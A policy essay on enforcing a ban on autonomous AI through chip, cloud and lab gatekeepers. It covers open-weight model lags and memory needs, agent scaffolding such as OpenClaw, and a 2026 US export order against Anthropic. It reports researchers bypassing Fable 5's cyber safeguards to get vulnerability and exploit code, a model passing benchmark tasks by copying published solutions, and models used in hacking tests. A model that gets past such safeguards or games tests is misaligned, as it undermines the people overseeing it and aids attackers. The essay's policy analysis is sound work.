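All the lags start at the closed model's release, so they exclude the time a lab has a model before releasing it. They also depend on how fast the frontier is moving. On general capability, Epoch AI puts the four-month gap at 8 points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which is a large step for such a short time. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at hacking, although it was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out.

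The tests most relevant to a ban on autonomous AI are those in which a model works alone. In one such test, AISI has models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got as far as Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. A run cost roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5. The network had no active defenders, and AISI considers this comparison weaker evidence than its tests of single skills because it has only a few such networks. AISI also warns that open models may not match the jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

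AISI values the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. Alexander makes a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which puts the lag at about six months and is neutral on banning open models. He argues that if the closed models are safe, they can use those months to warn people and plan a defence. Six months is useful for repairing software but much less useful for enforcing a ban, because a warning doesn't give anyone the power to recall released weights.

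### Training caps and open models

A cap on training compute stops open models only if it is low, because their developers use relatively little compute. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, a score of 148 on its capability index, against 147 for Grok 4, released six months earlier. It estimates that K2.5 took 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 86 times less than Grok 4. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,900 H100s could complete the K2.5 run in 90 days. The margins of error on the two scores overlap, and the compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but even a large error in that estimate would leave a wide gap in compute.

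Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is about 170 times K2.5's training compute, so it would not have affected that model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities above 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also more than K2.5's training compute. MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have forbidden K2.5, but such a low limit needs a much larger licensing system.

Open developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's leading model to train Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). Where distillation is important, the owner of the hosted model is still a kind of gatekeeper, because it can refuse customers who seem to be collecting its outputs.

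### How much memory a model needs

Whether an open model can escape the remaining gatekeepers depends largely on its size. A computer has to hold all the weights in memory to run the model at a useful speed, and the memory follows from a short calculation:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly store each parameter as a 16-bit number. Rounding the parameters to 4 bits saves memory but makes the model slightly worse. At 4 bits, a model with a trillion parameters takes 500 gigabytes (GB). An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs at least seven of them. A model with 27 billion parameters takes 13.5 GB and fits on a good laptop.

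| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | 80 GB chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laptop-sized model | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1, or a good laptop |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 31 billion | 15.5 GB | 1, or a good gaming card |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | About 120 billion | 60 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 235 billion | 118 GB | 2 |
| A trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |

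These are minimum figures, since the chips also need memory for the text the model is working on. Many large models do less arithmetic by using only some of their parameters for each word. Qwen3-235B, for example, uses 22 billion of its 235 billion. This makes it faster but hardly reduces the memory it needs, because the next word may require any of the parameters.

Most people who want to run Kimi K3 therefore have to rent chips, so a cloud provider can still act as a gatekeeper by turning them away, even after the lab has given up that role. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which defends open weights, accepts that companies providing access to models are often in the best position to police misuse.

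It is an imperfect one. Seven H100s cost a little over $200,000 and draw about 10 kilowatts with their supporting equipment, so a medium-sized company could keep them in its own server room. Someone willing to accept much slower output could instead hold the weights in a workstation's ordinary memory, which is cheaper. Storing and moving the weights is even easier. At 4 bits, Kimi K3 would fit on one two-terabyte drive, and a one-gigabit internet connection could transfer it in about three hours.

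Chip registers set their thresholds by arithmetic speed, but running a large model also depends heavily on memory. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered. Kimi K3 needs 18 H100s, just over the limit. But Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and 141 GB of memory, so ten or eleven of them could hold the model and stay unregistered. A government that wanted to know who could run large open models would have to count memory as well.

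Small models no longer have a gatekeeper. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory, enough for at most 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

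Suppose a hosted model crossed a ban's capability limit in January 2027. If open developers kept to the lags estimated since May 2026 in the first table, a comparable open model would be available to download between May and August. If the estimate for gaming cards still holds, a comparable model that runs on a home computer would follow between July 2027 and January 2028. After that, only a search of private machines could find every copy.

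### The American debate of 2026

American policy on open weights had been fairly relaxed. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered only closed weights, and a 2025 article in Just Security argued that export controls on open models would be porous. According to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025), Kratsios said that August that policymakers had been debating a ban a year earlier, and he suggested that the Trump administration opposed export controls on open models.

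Kimi K3 reopened the question. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model came close to the performance of American models at a fraction of the cost, and that the administration weighed sanctions against Chinese labs it accused of distilling American models. The Commerce Department had already considered putting several of those labs on its Entity List. According to SiliconANGLE, the listing would have required American companies to get a licence to obtain the labs' models.

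Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the industry's response, an open letter of 24 July called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and many smaller companies signed it. Its main arguments are that open weights increase competition, give customers control over their own data and tools, and reduce dependence on a few closed models, any of which could fail or be breached. The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but it opposes prohibition.

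Many of the signatories have a commercial reason to want free models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent those chips out. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI sells access to closed models. Two days before the letter's date, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described OpenAI as an opponent of open models.

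Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). It doesn't want a blanket ban either. In a post for Anthropic on 27 July, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed three other measures:

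- Keep powerful chips and chip-making equipment out of China, and crack down on smuggling.
- Deter industrial-scale distillation.
- Test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

Amodei's objection to a ban on business use is convincing when the concern is terrorism or cyberattacks, but less so for a ban on autonomous AI. That ban would partly target law-abiding companies that want to replace staff with agents, and most of them would obey it.

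Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, examine what a ban on open weights would involve and whether anyone could implement it. The easiest step for the United States would be to forbid its own labs to publish weights, but that would mainly affect models already behind the Chinese ones. An August 2026 article in Just Security argues that closing American open models would send the rest of the world to Chinese ones. A ban on hosting would cover Hugging Face and the large clouds but would not affect foreign hosts or existing copies. To stop the next Chinese release, Washington would have to prevent the model's training by restricting chips or distillation, or persuade Beijing to intervene. According to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Beijing has not settled how to balance openness with control.

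Khawam similarly concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are such a chokepoint for the largest models. Controls on them slow the training of new models and limit how many copies of an existing model a country can run at once. The limits would have to be far lower than they are now to stop anyone from running a few copies. The American rule on remote access requires a licence only above about 758 H100s, which is enough to run around a hundred copies of a trillion-parameter model.

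A less drastic option is to decide model by model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release in which developers may release a model more openly if they have stronger evidence that it is safe. This would be a release licence, and Amodei's mandatory tests could supply the evidence. He admits that testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to take part. As of August 2026, American rules didn't require such testing even within the US. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk apparently left out open ones.

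### Whether weights are speech

A US requirement to get a licence before publishing model weights might violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The closest precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission under an export rule, and he sued. A district court held that the program's source code was speech and that the rule was therefore an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking.

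A Lawfare essay that recounts the case argues against a similar right to distribute weights. Programmers write source code in a language others can read and use it to explain ideas to one another, but nobody can learn an idea by reading a trillion weights. Another Lawfare essay takes the opposite view, that rules aimed at language models deserve strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling need and choose the least restrictive way to meet it. Supporters can point out that developers make language models out of speech and people use them to produce more of it.

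In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but recommends building the protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court described suitable protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to defend a refusal, and carry the burden of proof.

Vagle's advice is prudent because publishing weights is irreversible. If a judge suspended a badly drafted law for an afternoon, a lab could lawfully publish its weights, and the government could not recover the copies even if it won on appeal. The constitutional problem is much smaller for the other supplier controls, because a rule about selling chips or running a data centre regulates trade in equipment, whatever the customer wants to express with it.

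### Privacy and concentrated power

Open weights address 1a3orn's fear that governments will read what people write to AI. AISI lists private hosting as a benefit of open models, because no data goes back to the provider. Someone who runs a model on a laptop doesn't have to trust a company's promise to delete conversations or a government's promise not to tap the data centre. But the same privacy would equally hide an autonomous agent, and no supplier could distinguish it from someone writing a diary or working through a legal problem.

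Open models also protect their users from losing access. A provider can't change or withdraw a model that a hospital runs on its own computers. In June, by contrast, every customer of Claude Fable 5 lost access at once. This protection matters most to countries without their own frontier labs. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the American security think tank CNAS, treats the future of open models as a question of national independence. Gomes cites a count of the places where cloud companies offer AI chips, with 49 in China and the United States together and 52 in all other countries. A government elsewhere that can't train its own model can at least download one and adapt it to its language and laws.

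How far open weights spread power depends on how much memory a model needs. In remarks reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei argues that open weights only partly address the concentration of power because people still need compute to train and run the models. He is right about the largest models. Publishing Kimi K3 takes power from labs that sell access, but much of that power goes to the companies that own chips, several of which signed the July letter. Small models make their users more independent but are less capable.

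Supporters also argue that open models help defenders. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, the company used the open model GLM-5.2 to help protect itself, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face's head, Clement Delangue, believes that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article, Papadatos, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, and that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

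The evidence so far supports both. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A browser maker can respond by delivering its fixes faster, but biological attacks may be harder to defend against. Amodei worries that a capable model could help somebody quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while defending against one would take years.

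### Whether restriction displaces risk

Gomes argues that restricting open models may make people less safe. If lawful access disappears and nothing replaces it, users will turn to unofficial copies, foreign clouds and providers outside Western law, where their activity can no longer be audited. Gomes thinks subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more of this activity auditable, though not that of people determined to evade oversight.

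Events in June seem to illustrate this. Lawfare recounts that the day after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use it, and advertised access without borders. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Neither developer could have produced a model in a day or two, so the order didn't cause the releases, but it gave foreign customers a good reason to prefer these models.

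Gomes's other evidence is mostly indirect. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which shows that people evade hardware controls. In a 2025 survey, 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that their staff were using forbidden public AI tools, which were not necessarily open models. Both findings show that some activity continues out of sight. Restriction increases the total risk only if that activity is more dangerous than everything the rule prevents, and nobody has measured this. Driving a criminal's experiments underground could matter far more than driving a hobbyist's there.

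The argument also applies more strongly to general restrictions than to a narrow ban. People forbidden to use any open model lose something valuable and will look for substitutes. If the law forbids only models above a dangerous level of capability, nearly everyone can do their work with a legal model, and demand for illegal copies should be much smaller.

Gomes would prefer to let the weights circulate and put the controls into the chips. Each chip would produce a signed record of what it was running (attestation) and would run more slowly on work it couldn't attest. An international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system. This would restore a gatekeeper for models the size of Kimi K3, because they need many advanced chips.

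Gomes acknowledges that older hardware and civil liberties are problems for the plan. Chips already sold don't have the feature, and a laptop can run a 27-billion-parameter model without a new chip. Extending attestation to laptops would make personal computers report on their owners.

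## Agent software that turns permitted models into autonomous ones

A language model only produces text. To make it act, somebody has to add scaffolding (also called a harness), a program that carries out the actions described in the model's text and sends the results back to the model. Anyone can add scaffolding, whether the model runs on their own laptop or a company hosts it.

### How the loop works

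The tutorial *minimal agent* describes an AI agent as "just a big loop". For a coding agent, the steps are:

1. The user types a task, such as fixing an error in a file.
2. The program sends the task to the model.
3. The model's reply includes an action, such as a command to open the file.
4. The program runs that command on the computer.
5. The program adds the output to its record of the conversation and sends the whole record back to the model.
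6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the model replies that it has finished.

If the program waits at step 4 for a person to approve each command, the model is a supervised tool. Changing a line or two of code removes that wait and lets the model work alone.

The tutorial's first version of an agent takes 50 lines of code. In *Code Golf*, Mann wrote a working agent in 821 bytes of PHP, about the length of a long paragraph, and ran it with a model on the same machine.

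Even a very short agent can work well. According to the project's own description, SWE-bench's *mini-swe-agent*, the core of mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of Python, plus a little more to connect it to a model and a computer. Its only tool is the command line, and it works with any language model.

Its developers also run SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The agent has to change the code to pass tests it can't see. Mini-SWE-agent solved 65 per cent of the problems in July 2025, according to SWE-bench. By October 2026 it was doing much better with newer models. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that with Claude Opus 5.5 it solved 93.1 per cent of 391 ordinary problems and 37 of the 45 hardest. By the benchmark's ratings, each of those 45 would take a programmer more than an hour. An attempt at one cost $0.39 on average.

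### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

AutoGPT, a free program that appeared in March 2023, put OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop of this kind and let it divide a goal into smaller tasks. Within weeks it became one of the most popular projects on GitHub. It often repeated the same steps or lost track of the goal, and it rarely finished long tasks.

OpenClaw, the equivalent craze of 2026, works well enough for people to give it access to their email and calendars. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports that Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. The software runs on the user's own device, takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps, and can use hosted or open-weight models. One student told his OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do, and later found that it had made him a dating profile and was screening matches.

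Willison (2026) noted in mid-February that the project had attracted 600 contributors and 196,000 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks) in under three months. By 26 August it had about 388,000 stars. *Agents Unleashed* reports that the program was installed millions of times within a few days and that Mac Minis sold out because hobbyists wanted a separate machine to run their agents around the clock. Stars measure interest more than use, and many people may have installed the program and forgotten it.

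By August, GitHub users had made about 81,000 forks, which are copies of the code that their owners can change. A government could order the OpenClaw Foundation to make the agent pause for human approval, but the owners of the forks could leave the pause out. The maintainers told GitHub that even their own attempts to restrict what the agent can access had drawn complaints from users.

### What this does to the chokepoint argument

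The third premise of the chokepoint argument is that controlling suppliers prevents the acts the ban forbids. But someone who connects OpenClaw to a lawful model doesn't need to buy advanced chips or train a model. If the ban forbids autonomous AI, this person has broken it using free software on an ordinary computer.

Whether a supplier can stop agent software from making a permitted model autonomous depends on where the model runs. The owner of a hosted model can refuse the software's requests, and a cloud provider can refuse to rent out the chips needed to run a very large open model. No supplier can stop someone from using an open model that fits on a laptop.

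How much that last case matters depends on how much ability a scaffold can add to a model. Limits on training would achieve almost nothing if software could make a weak model very capable. But if an agent's ability comes mostly from the model, people at home can build only agents as capable as the models they can run.

### How much comes from the model

Most direct comparisons on coding tasks find that the choice of scaffold makes little difference to what a model can do. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial scaffolds, each tuned to its maker's own models, with METR's general-purpose ones. It measured time horizon, the length of task a model can complete about half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. With Anthropic's Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a plain loop in 50.7 per cent of statistical resamplings. With GPT-5,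 OpenAI's Codex, itself a simple loop, beat a more complicated METR scaffold in only 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR adds that people mostly use the commercial products interactively and check on the work, which its tests don't allow.

Liu and Han ran the same model in the same scaffold twice, a control that most earlier studies lacked. On the 45 hardest problems, changing the scaffold changed 13 per cent of results, the same share as rerunning with nothing changed, while changing the model changed 26 per cent. Some models' scores did vary with the scaffold. OpenCode, a popular open-source scaffold, was 8 to 9 points behind the other two with one Qwen model but 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent with one DeepSeek model.

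*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. The choice of scaffold had a much larger effect on the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) used per solved problem, which varied by a factor of up to 40.

Other studies find that scaffolds matter much more. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on general tasks such as web research and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points between the best and worst scaffold, or 14 points when including attempts affected by a software fault. The scaffolds didn't all have the same tools, and the models ran without their usual reasoning, so the gap could be different in normal use. The results did not support Starace's prediction that better models would depend less on their scaffolds.

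Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard and found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did, after accounting for price. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. Most of the scaffolds in their data were built for one particular test, which probably makes the effect larger than it would be elsewhere.

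Scaffolding also helps more when memory is short. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to about 20,000 tokens at a time. The model solved 72 of 169 problems with a scaffold that shortened old results as space ran out and stepped in when the work stalled, compared with 43 without those changes. Home computers have little memory to spare once they have loaded a model, so the people furthest from any supplier's oversight may gain the most from better scaffolding.

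These studies only compare one scaffold with another, and a model still needs some scaffold to act. They suggest that a basic loop supplies most of what an agent needs and that elaborate versions mainly save money or help in special conditions. A ban on sophisticated agent software would therefore achieve little, since anyone could write a simple replacement in an afternoon. An American ban on publishing such software would also run into the Bernstein ruling on source code.

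The history of mini-SWE-agent supports the same conclusion. Its design has stayed very simple, yet its score rose from 65 per cent in July 2025 to the equivalent of about 92 per cent in October 2026. Nearly all of that gain must have come from better models. However, the test conditions were not identical, and models may have memorised some of the solutions, which have been public for years.

### The 2023 estimates

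Scaffolding looked more powerful in the year of AutoGPT. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a finished model, including scaffolding, web browsing and further training on special data. They expressed each benefit as a compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

A technique's gain is C′/C, where C is the compute that trained the model and C′ is the compute that would have been needed to reach the same score without the technique. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. One scaffold raised the score on a programming test more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have, though it used about 80 times as much inference. With that scaffold, a model trained at MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have done as well on the test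 as a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP without it.

These gains applied to particular tasks, and the researchers had little confidence in any single figure. Labs have since built some of the same techniques into training, so models now learn to reason step by step and use tools before anyone adds a scaffold. The team behind SWE-bench put great effort into special tools for its first agent in 2024 and found a year later that better models no longer needed many of them.

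### What labs and hosts can refuse

Defenders of supplier control can therefore answer that scaffolding costs little to build, while training a model to work alone for hours is expensive. AutoGPT and OpenClaw use much the same loop, and the main difference between them is the several years that a few labs spent training better models. If those labs didn't train models for long tasks, hobbyists with the same free software would have only something like AutoGPT.

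Labs that host their models can also limit how customers use them. A host could cap the number of steps a model takes without a new message from a person, or refuse to let it use outside tools. The host might not have to read the messages to notice a model running in a loop. In Liu and Han's tests, one model took 141 steps on a hard problem in mini-SWE-agent, and the program resent the whole earlier conversation at each step. Model vendors already recognise such repeated text automatically, because they charge less for it.

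But a lawful coding assistant produces the same pattern. A host also can't tell whether a person approved each step or the customer wrote a script that always answers yes. To find out, the host would have to look at what the customer was doing, which brings back the problem of reading people's messages.

Hosts have little commercial reason to look for agent software, since they sell agents such as Claude Code and Codex themselves. That fits Kraakman's case for making gatekeepers legally responsible, because the host can prevent the misconduct but earns money from it. A ban would be easiest to enforce against the labs' own products, because a regulator can find them on public websites.

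Gundlach and colleagues speculate that labs may gain further control by training a model and its scaffold together, so that neither works as well without the other. So far the advantage looks small. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 did about 2 points better on ordinary problems in Claude Code than in either of the other scaffolds, but the difference was not significant. On the hardest problems, it did no better in Claude Code.

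### Agents built on open weights

Relying on labs for enforcement is difficult because some of them publish models already trained for autonomous work. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes the models inside coding agents as increasingly specialised for code and for acting as agents. People who download a published model of this kind get the results of that expensive training for free.

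*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gave models 50 minutes for each of 642 programming tasks, which often involve changing several files. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 solved 97.5 per cent in mini-SWE-agent, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 solved 95.6 per cent. The best closed system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, solved 99.4 per cent. The scores are close partly because the test has become too easy. On the 51 hardest tasks, Kimi K3 solved 88.2 per cent, GLM-5.3 solved 84.3 per cent and Claude Opus 5 solved 98 per cent.

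Kimi K3 is too big for a home computer, but smaller models have also improved. Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on their own machines. Using mini-SWE-agent, it solved about 76 per cent of the whole set of problems, including 79.3 per cent of the ordinary ones and 17 or 18 of the 45 hardest. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one of the leading closed models of late 2025, had scored 74 per cent with the same agent.

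The model's score comes from running it at 16-bit precision, and the 4-bit version that fits on a good laptop would probably score somewhat lower. Even so, an ordinary person can now run a coding agent about as good as the best one available a year earlier, and no company can switch it off.

Users may be able to improve these models further. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues found that the extra training for the techniques they studied typically used less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original training. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s, if it had enough memory, would take about three and a half months to supply 1 per cent of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5. This is only a rough guide, because training a model to work alone for days may need much more.

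The reply about expensive training therefore holds for the most capable future agents, but not for agents at the level of today's open models, which have already been released. Fixing software faults for up to 50 minutes is also much less demanding than running a company or a research programme. A ban could still rely on the labs if it covered only systems capable of running a company or a research programme, but not if it covered all autonomous systems.

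### Three ways to write the ban

Legislators could define a banned AI by how much compute was used to train it, what it can do in tests, or how people use it. The table shows which suppliers could enforce each definition and what would be left to the police.

| What the ban forbids | Suppliers that could enforce it | What it misses | What is left to policing individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training above a compute limit | Chip makers, cloud providers, labs | Agents built on models below the limit | Secret training on unregistered chips |
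| Releasing or running a model that tests above a capability limit | Labs, hosts, download sites | Abilities that appear only with later scaffolds | Copies of open models above the limit, and people who improve permitted ones |
| Running any model autonomously | Hosts of closed models, cloud providers | Agents that look like supervised tools | Everyone who runs an agent on their own machine |

A limit on training compute is the easiest rule to enforce through suppliers, and it doesn't require watching how people use models. But scaffolding uses no training compute, so the limit doesn't apply to it. A government could allow for this by setting the limit lower. If it judged scaffolding and similar techniques to be worth a tenfold increase in compute, it would choose 10²⁶ FLOP instead of Aguirre's 10²⁷. Lowering the limit brings more chip owners under the rules, and every agent built on a model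 below the limit is still lawful.

A capability limit targets the danger more directly. Labs would test each model before release, government testers would check the results, and hosts would withdraw any model that failed. But the score depends partly on the scaffold. Opus 4.7's score differs by 28 points between scaffolds, so it could be legal in one and illegal in another. Gundlach and colleagues recommend trying several scaffolds and taking the best result to measure a system's maximum ability. A lab that wants its model to pass has a reason to choose a poor scaffold, so the government would need to run its own tests, which free minimal agents make easier.

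Nobody can know what scaffolds will exist in a year. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a "safety buffer", in which precautions begin below the capability level that testers consider dangerous. If a hosted model turns out to be more capable than the tests showed, the government can have it withdrawn. An open model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it, so its buffer has to be large enough at release.

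The tests would also have to be much better than most existing ones. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 problems would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in the previous version of their benchmark, many of which rejected correct answers. They also found that a model had passed 351 tasks while copying published solutions from GitHub, and it passed only 237 of those once they blocked access. A company whose product was about to become illegal would certainly raise such faults in court.

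A ban on autonomous use targets autonomous agents most directly, but it is the hardest to enforce. It would cover agents regardless of which model they used, while assistants that wait for approval would stay legal. Hosts could enforce part of the ban, and businesses would mostly obey it because they have staff who could report them and assets to lose. Enforcing it against everyone else would require finding people who run agents in private, and a search of their computers might reveal only a lawful model and a hundred lines of code.

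Agents need accounts with other companies to send messages, buy things or move money, so banks and messaging services could also help enforce a ban by refusing accounts that a program seems to control. But OpenClaw uses its owner's accounts, so a bank that wanted to be certain would have to keep checking that a person was at the keyboard, which would mean routinely monitoring every customer.

A government could avoid this by applying the rule on use only to organisations. China took a similar approach in March 2026, when it moved to restrict state agencies, state-owned companies and banks from using OpenClaw because of security risks. It began with institutions despite its surveillance powers. At the same time, several local governments were offering support to businesses built on the software.

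Such a rule, combined with a limit on how capable the models labs release may be, would leave hobbyists free to run agents on permitted models. That is tolerable if the limit keeps those models well below the dangerous level. If a model above the limit gets out, hobbyists can make it autonomous within minutes, and the government would again have to choose between searching their computers and waiting for one of the agents to do harm.

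## Whether democracies can use these powers lawfully and keep them in place

To enforce a limit on what labs may release, a government must be able to order a lab to act, defend that order in court and keep the rule in force after the next election. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic is the clearest example so far of a democracy getting a frontier model switched off, although officials were using export law, not enforcing a ban on autonomous AI.

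### The June 2026 order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

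The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It imposed a licence requirement covering every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

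The two sides disagree about whether this was necessary. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, as saying that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow. It later reported that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

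Before the government relented, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests for help with code more often than before. The government's testers at CAISI examined both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to future models that matter for national security, quick warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and staff and compute for joint research.

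On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. The Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to GovConWire, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". That sounds like a licensing decision, but in an executive order of 2 June the government had set up only a voluntary review of new models and disclaimed any intention to license them.

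### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The letter became public on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The bureau doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments first. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

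The Commerce Department cited two provisions for its order. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, so it is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Japanese.

A more basic problem is that using a hosted model may not involve an export at all. American rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". But someone using a hosted model sees only its answers, not its weights or code. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology. Its old advice that renting out computing power is not an export supports the same conclusion.

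The government could respond in two ways. It could argue that foreigners can extract much of a model's ability by distillation, so access amounts to release. The deemed-export rule weakens this argument by exempting object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Alternatively, the government could treat some of the model's answers as controlled technology. Rozenshtein points out that the rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which could cover instructions for a cyberattack. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work.

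In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that existing law didn't clearly cover it. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November. The bureau's November rule on rented chips avoids this uncertainty by licensing the shipment of chips to data centres.

No court has decided whether the June order was legal. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. Anthropic chose to negotiate. It had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, so a long fight with the government would have hurt the company even if it had won.

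Export rules are also harder to challenge in court than most regulations. The Export Control Reform Act lets the bureau issue rules without prior public notice and comment, and it exempts the bureau's decisions from the statute that normally governs judicial review of agencies. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the bureau's powers, but those claims are harder to win than a claim that officials acted unreasonably.

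### Speed, reach and fair procedure

The order shows that a democracy can act quickly against a hosted model. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable, and the government got it removed in an evening by sending the company one letter. It didn't have to monitor any users, and the order took effect in every country without other governments' consent. But the order didn't affect Kimi K2.7, which could reproduce the same exploit if Anthropic's tests were right.

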